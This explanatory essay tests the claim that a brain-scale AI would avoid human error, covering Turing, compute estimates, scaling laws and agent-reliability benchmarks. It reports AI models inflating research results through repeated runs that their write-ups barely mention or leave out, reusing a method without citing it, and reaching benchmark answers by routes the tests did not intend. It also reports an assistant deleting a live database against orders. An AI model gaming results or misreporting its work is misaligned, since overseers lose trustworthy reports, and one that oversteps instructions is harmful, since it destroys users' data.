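# Whether an AI system with human-brain-scale computation would be more reliable than humans because it avoids human error

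## The claim and its premises

One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a machine with as much computing power as a human brain could do the work a brain does, and do it more reliably than people because it would be free of human error. Brain-scale computation here means enough computing power to run a system that performs tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Published estimates of that amount differ widely, but the argument does not depend on any particular figure.

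The hope behind this claim predates electronics. In 1842 the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned, and Ada Lovelace translated and annotated it. Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine* opens by dividing mathematical work into a part that is mechanical, because it follows precise and invariable laws that a physical mechanism can carry out, and a part that needs reasoning. Few people would now dispute that a machine is more dependable than a clerk at the mechanical part. The argument about brain-scale machines assumes that this dependability extends to reasoning, which is not obvious.

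### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine can have as much computation as a human brain.
2. That much computation is enough for human-level performance.
3. People are unreliable because of faults peculiar to human beings, such as fatigue, boredom and wandering attention.
4. A machine lacks those faults and brings no comparable faults of its own.
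5. So the machine would be more reliable than people.

Premise 4 combines two claims. The first, that a machine does not get tired, is close to trivial. The second, that nothing else replaces tiredness as a source of error, is harder to defend because it is a substantial claim about how the machine works. Someone who has noticed only that machines don't get tired may feel that they have established both.

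The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 2. Human-level performance includes human mistakes, so a machine that only matched people would make about as many errors as they do, whatever the causes. The conclusion requires a machine with human competence but without the human errors, which assumes that the competence and the errors have different causes.

The conclusion can mean that the machine would make no errors (the strong version) or that it would make fewer or less harmful errors than people (the weak version). A single wrong answer refutes the strong version, unless its defenders add that redundancy and checking would catch the error, which is a separate argument. Testing the weak version requires measuring machines and people on the same work, including how much harm their errors do, because a machine can make fewer errors and still do more harm. If it errs half as often as a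 person but its average error does ten times as much harm, it does five times as much harm in total. The weak version also needs only a weaker form of premise 4, since the machine may have faults of its own, provided that they do less harm than the human faults it avoids.

### Calculators and learned systems

Suppose a bookkeeper wants the total of two accounts, 34,957 and 70,764, which is 105,721. A tired clerk who adds by hand and forgets to carry the one from the tens column will write 105,621. A working adding machine will not make that mistake. But if the bookkeeper mistypes the second figure as 70,664, the machine adds the figures entered correctly and still displays 105,621, the same wrong total that the clerk reached.

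The idea of an error-free machine comes from digital computers, and the reasons for their dependability are well understood. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared the digital computer with a human computer, then meaning a person who calculated by following fixed rules and had no authority to depart from them. The machine stores the rules as a table of instructions, and engineers build its control unit so that it necessarily carries them out correctly and in the right order. To write such a program, one asks the human computer how the work is done and translates the answer into a table. The hardware moves between states so distinct that one can ignore the chance of confusing them, so small disturbances do not grow from step to step as they do in the weather. Turing also pointed out, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*,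 that a digital machine can work with as many digits as one likes if it is given slightly more equipment.

A learned system, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, gets its behaviour mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Programmers still write code for it, but the code specifies only a general form of calculation, which contains very many adjustable numbers, and a procedure for adjusting them. The procedure runs the calculation on an example, compares the output with what the trainers wanted, and shifts the numbers slightly to bring the two closer. After enough rounds, the system does well on the examples and, if training has gone well, on new cases. Nobody wrote the rule it ends up with, and that rule is hard to work out from the numbers.

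Turing proposed writing a program for something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He observed that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

A learned system runs on ordinary digital hardware, which adds and multiplies as dependably as any calculator. A large system may do billions of these operations to produce one sentence without making an arithmetic error. But training determined which operations it does, and nothing guarantees that they are the right ones for the question. When the sentence is false, the usual explanation is that the system correctly carried out the wrong calculation. So premise 4 is most plausible for calculators, but the machines that have come closest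 to satisfying premise 2 are learned systems.

### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing met the idea that machines cannot make mistakes as an objection to thinking machines. Critics in his day had lists of things that no machine would ever do, and making mistakes stood on them beside falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing put the complaint in terms of his imitation game, a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The questioner need only set some arithmetic, the critics supposed, and the machine's "deadly accuracy" would give it away. His quick answer was that a machine programmed for the game would put in mistakes on purpose. (The bookkeeper's figures are his. In a specimen dialogue earlier in the paper, a player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621. Turing passes over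 the error without comment.)

His fuller answer was that the objection depends on confusing two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion is a false output, such as an untrue equation or English sentence. Philosophers like to ignore faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions that by definition cannot make errors of functioning. In this sense, abstract machines never make mistakes. But once someone attaches a meaning to a machine's output, that output can be false, and a machine in perfect working order might type "0 = 1" repeatedly.

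Turing admitted that this example was perverse, and he gave a better one. A machine might draw conclusions by scientific induction, which means generalising from observed cases to unobserved ones. "We must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results," he wrote. Errors are likely because many rules fit any limited set of observations, and those rules give different predictions for the next case. Turing's illustration was the English child who has heard only English, decides that everybody speaks it, and concludes that learning French is silly. The child makes this mistake without any malfunction, because the evidence was too narrow and the child could not tell that from the evidence alone. An inductive method could be lucky on every case that anyone tries, but it is not guaranteed to be right, and the same applies to learned systems because they are inductive in this sense.

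Later philosophers have asked who is at fault for an error of conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains it as a correct machine's failure to do the task people wanted, which can happen when a program meets its specification but the specification does not express what the users need. This is somewhat narrower than Turing's wording, which requires only a false output, but it covers a machine that was given the wrong sum. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, goes further and argues that, strictly speaking, computers never compute wrongly. He attributes bad designs, programs and inputs to the mistakes of designers, programmers and users. He extends the point to broken hardware. A circuit built to signal only when both of its inputs are on might drift until it signals when either is on. In his view, the component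 has malfunctioned, but it now computes the second rule correctly. He also cites Babbage, who was twice asked whether his engine would give right answers if given wrong figures, and who could not understand the confusion behind the question.

Dewhurst may be right about the concept of computation, but the bookkeeper's total is still 100 short. We can attribute every error to a person or to a change in the hardware instead of to the machine, and premise 4 is then true as a statement about blame. The conclusion, however, is about how often people who rely on the machine get the right answer, and assigning blame doesn't change that.

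### Infallible or intelligent

A human clerk who knew the accounts might have noticed that the total looked low. Turing described this difference between people and machines three years before his paper on the imitation game, in a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The archive copy is Turing (1947), *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, and Jack Copeland printed the text in *The Essential Turing* (2004). Turing said that a person doing calculations can usually use some common sense to judge how accurate an answer is, but that with a digital machine, mathematicians would have to prove limits on the error. He added that the machine would follow its instructions without any sense of proportion, so people were bound to run into trouble unless they said exactly what they meant.

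Turing's best-known remark on error comes from the same lecture, where he was answering an argument that intelligent machinery is a contradiction in terms. Logicians, including Turing, had shown that for certain logical systems no machine can tell with certainty, for every formula, whether it is provable. A machine built to do this must therefore sometimes fail to answer. According to the argument, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and should eventually reach a decision.

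Turing replied that the comparison was unfair. He argued that the machine fails to answer only because its makers do not allow it to be wrong. If it could give an occasional wrong answer, it would be in the same position as the mathematician, who also blunders while trying out new techniques. People overlook his blunders and give him another chance, but they would probably not do the same for the machine. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that several theorems show almost exactly that, but they do not address how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not expected to be infallible.

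In a 1948 report for the laboratory, he gave an arithmetical example. He imagined the future mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a boy in a class with six additions to do. In the first five, the numbers rise by equal steps, so a clever child can use a short formula. The sixth is 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, in steps of 11, except that the ninth number is 112 instead of 111. The formula gives 17 terms with an average of 111, for a total of 1,887, but the true total is 1,888. The duller children, adding one number at a time, would probably get it right. Gauss calculates correctly but, like the bookkeeper's machine, does the wrong sum. His error comes from the same eye for patterns that makes him quick, rather than from a typing mistake.

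The theorems behind the 1947 remark show that no machine can correctly answer every question in certain classes. They do not show that an intelligent machine must err often, on everyday questions, or more than people do.

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) examines simple problems that can be stated in many equivalent ways. In one of them, a patient receives two treatments at different dose rates, and the task is to reach a fixed total dose in the least time. If each problem has a single fixed wording, some program gets every one right. But a program that must accept every equivalent wording and always give an answer will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited memory and time, so more computing power does not solve the problem. Allowing the program to say "I don't know" does, at least for these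 problems. The paper proves that a program exists which, within a set time, either gives a correct answer with a valid explanation or gives up.

The wordings that defeat the program are odd, though. They describe numbers using computer code. The failures that Bastounis and colleagues construct draw on the program's own code and can be slightly longer than the program, although shorter ones also exist. These failures refute the strong version of the claim for any machine that must answer everything, but they provide very little evidence about error rates on the questions people ask.

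### Which premises survive

Turing expected a taught machine to be fallible because it had been taught, although one sentence of his 1950 paper seems to support premise 4. As printed, the sentence reads as a prediction that if a machine is taught, "human fallibility" is likely to be "omitted in a rather natural way". Copeland's note in *The Essential Turing* treats "omitted" as a presumable misprint. The paper's next sentence supports his reading, because Turing writes there that learnt processes never give complete certainty of result, since if they did they could not be unlearnt.

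The distinction between the two kinds of error therefore casts doubt on the second half of premise 4. A machine with no fatigue or hardware faults can still reach false conclusions, and a learned system does so by generalising from limited experience, as people do. This also weakens premise 3, because that source of error is not unique to humans, although fatigue and boredom may be. The distinction does not affect premises 1 and 2, which are about computing power and what it is sufficient for. Turing himself hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

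The strong version of the conclusion is unsupported because the first three premises do not rule out errors of conclusion. The weak version is still open. A machine that sometimes does the wrong sum may do so less often than a clerk forgets to carry, or its errors may do less harm. Only comparing the two at work can settle this.

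## What brain-scale computation provides

The first two premises of the argument need an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Neurons don't perform arithmetic one operation at a time, so researchers can't count the brain's operations directly. They estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, usually in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers written in a format like scientific notation.

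### Four ways to estimate it

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the computation needed. None of them finds the minimum. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when you have only one bridge to study. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

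Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which starts from the signals between brain cells. If a model reproduces the signals each cell sends in response to those it receives, it should perform the brain's tasks even if it leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cell. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, which send electrical pulses called spikes to one another across 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. If modeling the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

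That range also covers a fairly detailed model of what makes each neuron fire, and plausibly learning, though Carlsmith is less sure about learning. He guesses that the brain's other signalling mechanisms would add little, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise. The range could still be too low, since one group of researchers modelled a single neuron with a deep neural network, and at that level of detail the whole brain might need 10^21 FLOP/s. The range could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and a model may not need every one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger.

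The functional method starts with the computation needed to approximate the work of one part of the brain, and scales up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so his estimate scales up to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and neural networks that predict its output need much more computation. Scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20.

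Carlsmith also scaled up from EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts images into categories using about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that rate the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this to a whole brain, he guessed how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the program would need to match people. His middle guesses of 1% and a hundredfold, which he calls "very made-up", give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

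The limit method estimates a ceiling on the computation needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching the brain could in principle require more, since the brain may not work by operations of that kind. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because several experts he consulted were confident that the requirement is far lower.

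The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, because arithmetic units sit idle if data cannot reach them in time. One loose estimate implies 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and another implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentioned both but did not check them.

In his 2020 report "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?", Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at below 10%. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who talked to him may have leaned towards low figures.

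Other published figures are far higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, including several that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for emulating a brain, which means simulating its parts closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Their estimates rise with the level of detail, from 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons to 10^22 for the electrical activity in each small section of a neuron, and 10^25 if the simulation also tracks the chemicals involved in metabolism. Participants in their workshop thought these three levels the most plausible. The gap arises partly because a simulation that updates every connection at short, fixed intervals does work even when no spike arrives, whereas Carlsmith counts only the spikes.

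An accurate emulation would make arithmetic mistakes about as often as the person whose brain it copied, so it would also be a poor candidate for a machine free of human error. The argument depends on a machine that performs the brain's tasks in some other way, which makes Carlsmith's figures more relevant than Sandberg and Bostrom's.

### Running a system and training it

A machine this fast is no longer unusual. In 2020, Carlsmith cited Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. That single chip reaches Carlsmith's central figure, and newer chips are faster. It would take ten billion H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP/s.

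Real programs seldom sustain a chip's rated speed, and the system would also need enough memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would require more than a thousand H100s. A machine that didn't imitate the brain might need much less. Either way, large data centres have the hardware, and premise 1 looks fairly safe unless the highest estimates are right.

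Premise 2 holds only "given the right software", and a learned system gets its software from training. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, another image classifier, which uses about 10^10 operations to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine could in principle classify the image in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but the training would take almost three hours. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, played about five million games during training. So a machine may be fast enough to run software as capable as a brain even though nobody has the computation, data or knowledge to produce that software.

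A system's running speed is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. The image classifier ResNet-152 needed as many operations per image before training as after, but its answers before training were no better than guesses.

### The brain and the calculator

Brain-scale computation is not sufficient for reliability, because the human brain has it by definition and still makes mistakes. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, a clerk who forgets to carry the one when adding two five-digit numbers has the equivalent of up to 10^15 operations per second available for the task. For some tasks, that much computation isn't necessary either. A pocket calculator has almost none by comparison and hardly ever makes a mistake, and simple formulas have beaten expert judgement at some kinds of prediction.

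However, the calculator example applies to only a narrow range of tasks. Nobody has an exact procedure, like the one for addition, for diagnosing a patient or reviewing a contract, and a machine may well need a great deal of computation to do those things at all.

A proponent can reply that the brain errs because of its biology and history, not because of how much it computes. Carlsmith notes that the brain had to fit a limited volume and energy supply, grow from a limited genome and use slow, unreliable components, and that evolution could never redesign it from scratch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts shaky memory, weak self-control and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among the human mind's flaws. Computers store data exactly, and their designers can redesign them from scratch.

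This is a fair answer to the example of the brain, because if the brain errs from defects that a machine would lack, the brain's errors tell us little about the machine. But a proponent who gives this answer can no longer claim that computation provides the reliability. If people's mistakes don't come from a lack of computation, a machine won't avoid them by having the same amount. Its advantage would have to come from its design or training. A learned system also has its own history in its training data, much of which people wrote. The proponent therefore still has to defend premise 4.

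Marcus includes limited computing power in his list of human weaknesses, and some human errors come from it. For example, a chess player may overlook a move because there are too many to consider. A faster machine should make fewer mistakes of this kind.

### What more training buys

Researchers have measured a more direct link between computation and error, but it concerns the computation used in training. When they train similar systems with more and more of it, the error tends to fall along a smooth curve known as a scaling law:

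error = floor + A × C^(-a)

Here C is the total number of operations used in training, and A is a constant. The exponent a determines how quickly the error falls. The floor is the error that would remain however large C became.

Halving the part of the error above the floor requires multiplying C by 2^(1/a). If a is 0.05, this is 2^20, or about a million. Suppose a system has an error of 10 units, of which 4 are the floor. With a million times more computation, the other 6 units become 3 and the total falls to 7. Another million-fold increase brings the total to 5.5.

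Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the exponent of 0.05 in 2020, as an early result for language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Their curve had no floor. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a curve with a floor and found that developers had been training large models on too little data. Their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15 if model size and data grow in the best proportion, so halving the error above the floor takes about a hundred times as much computation. The research group Epoch AI reanalysed the same data in 2024, and its fit implies an exponent of about 0.18, which means about fifty times as much computation.

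Needing fifty times more computation to halve the error above the floor is far better than needing a million times more, but each further halving multiplies the computation by fifty again. At that rate, ten halvings would cut this error about a thousandfold and take roughly 10^17 times more computation. Developers can also improve the data or the training method, which may lower the error at every level of computation, but those gains don't come from computation alone.

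The "error" in these studies measures how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, not the share of questions it gets wrong. Part of the floor exists because most sentences can continue in several sensible ways, and a model that fails to guess which one the writer chose hasn't made a mistake in the ordinary sense. A small fall in this measure may go with a large gain in accuracy on one task and no gain on another, and reliability has tended to grow more slowly than accuracy. The curve is good evidence that more training computation helps, but a bookkeeper can't use it to predict how often a system will give a wrong answer. A speed of 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't correspond to any particular point on the curve, because C counts operations in training, not running speed.

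### Two recent tests

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave AI models a research problem and a large budget of computation. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a new technique for improving an already trained model. Each received 3,000 hours of time, worth thousands of dollars, on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. If one of these chips ran at 10^15 FLOP/s, that would equal about four months of brain-scale computation. Epoch AI compared their results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The method came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

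GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the researchers accounted for how much its technique slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye conclude that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good, and their transcripts show both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Extra computation made this problem worse, because every additional run was another chance of a lucky score. Tiredness did not cause this behaviour, though a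 tired researcher might do the same.

Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several poor results.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, while many human projects with similar budgets presumably produce nothing. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than they would have a year ago. But the inflated results don't depend on the comparison. Anyone using these models for research would have had to check their work, regardless of how much computation they used.

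The second test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation. The games have no instructions, so a player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup but 70.3% with the standard one. (The scoring rewards players for using few actions, so 70.3% is not simply the share of levels solved.)

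ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, explains how the setups differ. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The earlier version scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one.

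The higher score did not come from spending more, since the earlier model's best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the two changes raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much text. The official setup had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action.

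More reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra when its memory was poor. With the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. With the adapted setup, it scored above 98% at both settings, so the extra effort made almost no difference to its score.

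Competitors have also done well on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics processor. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's because the test conditions differed. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

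### Models of the world

Marcus gives a more general reason why computation isn't enough. In the essay that lists human weaknesses, he argues that a system cannot reason reliably unless it can maintain models of the world, "no matter how much memory or compute you might have". A model of the world is an internal representation of what a situation contains and how it changes, which lets a system predict the effect of an action. A bookkeeper with such a model knows that a transfer moves money from one account to another, so if the combined total changes, something has gone wrong. A system that only continues familiar patterns of figures has no such check, and in Marcus's view, more speed or memory would not give it one.

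When Marcus wrote the essay, he thought that people were very good at maintaining such models and that AI was still poor at it. His view of AI is now out of date, at least for some tasks. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules and developing its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. AI has also made great progress in mathematics, where one false step can ruin a long argument. As Faisal notes, Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems.

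Marcus's claim that reliable reasoning requires world models has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra did so well partly by building them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" and adds that the key question is how robust the ability is. But his claim is difficult to test, because unless researchers can identify a world model without looking at how well the system reasons, a defender can credit every success to a world model and blame every failure on the lack of one. ARC Prize's examination of what GPT-6 Astra wrote down is a step towards independent evidence.

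Even if Marcus is right, computation may help a system acquire such models. GPT-6 Astra is a learned system, so its ability to build them presumably came at least partly from training, which takes a great deal of computation. OpenAI has said little about how the system works, so it is hard to know how much of this ability comes from computation and how much from design.

The ability may also be uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He bases this on his own and other users' impressions, not on measurements. If this is right, the model can correctly solve a problem the user didn't ask about, and spending more computation on that problem would not correct the mistake.

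## What it means to be reliable

The argument concludes that a brain-scale machine would be more reliable than people. Being reliable involves more than being right often, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because most published test scores report only accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. Two colleagues with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how dependable they are. For example, one may make the same mistake every month, so everyone knows to look for it, while the other makes a different mistake each time and never sounds unsure.

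Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition suits an adding machine, because its maker can say what counts as a failure and what use to expect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the definition suits AI agents less well. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. It can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also meet any web page or instruction, so there is no fixed pattern of use from which to calculate a failure rate.

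### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge dangerous equipment, and found that the same four concerns recur under different names.

A system is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it runs under the same conditions. American aviation rules, for example, require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. A system is robust if it still performs well when conditions depart from normal. To check for this, regulators have aircraft sensors tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.

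A system is predictable if someone, ideally including the system itself, can tell when it is likely to fail. Air Canada's chatbot gave no sign of doubt when it wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages. The last dimension is limited severity of failure, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety. Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours but tolerates minor faults far more often. An assistant made by the software company Replit did badly on safety when it deleted a live database despite being told not to.

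A system can do well on one dimension of reliability and badly on another. An adding machine is consistent, but if a bookkeeper mistypes a figure, it shows a wrong total with no sign of the error.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose agent A always solves nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth, while agent B has a 90% chance of solving each of the ten. Both are 90% accurate. To measure the difference, Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of

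(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and then equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All of A's tasks score 1, including the one it always fails. All of B's score 0.8², or 0.64.

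| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance of solving a random task five times running | 90% | 59% |
| Chance of solving all ten tasks in one pass | 0% | 35% |

A is usually easier to plan around. After a few passes, the user knows which task it fails, gives that task to a person and trusts A with the other nine. A's developer can also reproduce the failure, which makes it easier to fix. Any of B's results may be wrong, so a user who can't tolerate mistakes has to check them all.

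B has the advantage in the last row of the table, though. If nobody else can do the tenth task, B at least sometimes succeeds. Where a wrong answer is easy to spot, the user can run B again. A's advantage also depends on the same tasks coming back. If every task is new and the user can't tell which ones resemble the tenth, A's failures are as hard to foresee as B's.

Inconsistency also limits how well an agent can predict its failures and warn the user. A could in principle report 100% confidence on nine tasks and 0% on the tenth. The best B can do before it starts is report 90% on every task, however well it knows its own abilities, although it might notice a slip afterwards. These figures don't measure how much harm a failure does, so that has to be measured separately.

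### Testing fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

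In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original tasks gives wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions as examples. Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26 tasks. Compared with the full set, accuracy was higher on these tasks, and most agents' confidence matched their success better. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its answer is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a faulty key can cause the same answer to be marked wrong every time.

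GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could sometimes find the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, describes how they closed three routes to those answers. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, folder names revealed which test they were taking, and some went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers.

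Each agent attempted every task five times with nothing changed. It also received five rewordings of each task, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout, or changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the records of the agents' work to find broken rules and judge how serious each violation was.

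The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

### What the tests found

Over the 26 months the models span, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On the tracker, which combines both benchmarks, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate solves 80.0% and has a reliability score of 0.85.

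The gap between accuracy and reliability looks wider than it is, because the two scales differ and even a very weak agent scores 0.69 for reliability. The more accurate agent's failure rate is about three quarters lower than the other's, and its shortfall in reliability is about half as large. Reliability therefore improves too, but by less than accuracy.

Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. With five attempts per task, a task's score falls to 0.36 if one attempt has a different outcome from the other four. An agent would average 0.85 if all five attempts had the same outcome on about three quarters of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. Using only five attempts also inflates the scores slightly. Agent B, whose true score is 0.64, would score 0.71 on average in such a test, because all five attempts at a task will often succeed by luck.

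An earlier version of the study scored the agents too low on outcome consistency. Its formula gave zero to every task on which the attempts did not all have the same outcome, until several readers pointed out the mistake. The 30% to 75% range for that measure in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the earlier version, is therefore out of date.

When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of actions but in a different order. The time and money they spent on a task also varied, especially on GAIA.

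Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2, released 21 months later, solved three times as many tasks, but its outcome consistency was only 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent gets 12.9% of the answers right and the most accurate gets 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

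Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a problem. Accuracy also explains part of the difference, since an agent that nearly always fails is consistent for that reason alone. The lowest possible consistency score is about 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy, about 0.34 at 79.2%, and zero at 50%. The same score of 0.84 is therefore a greater achievement for the stronger agent, and the measure depends more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intended.

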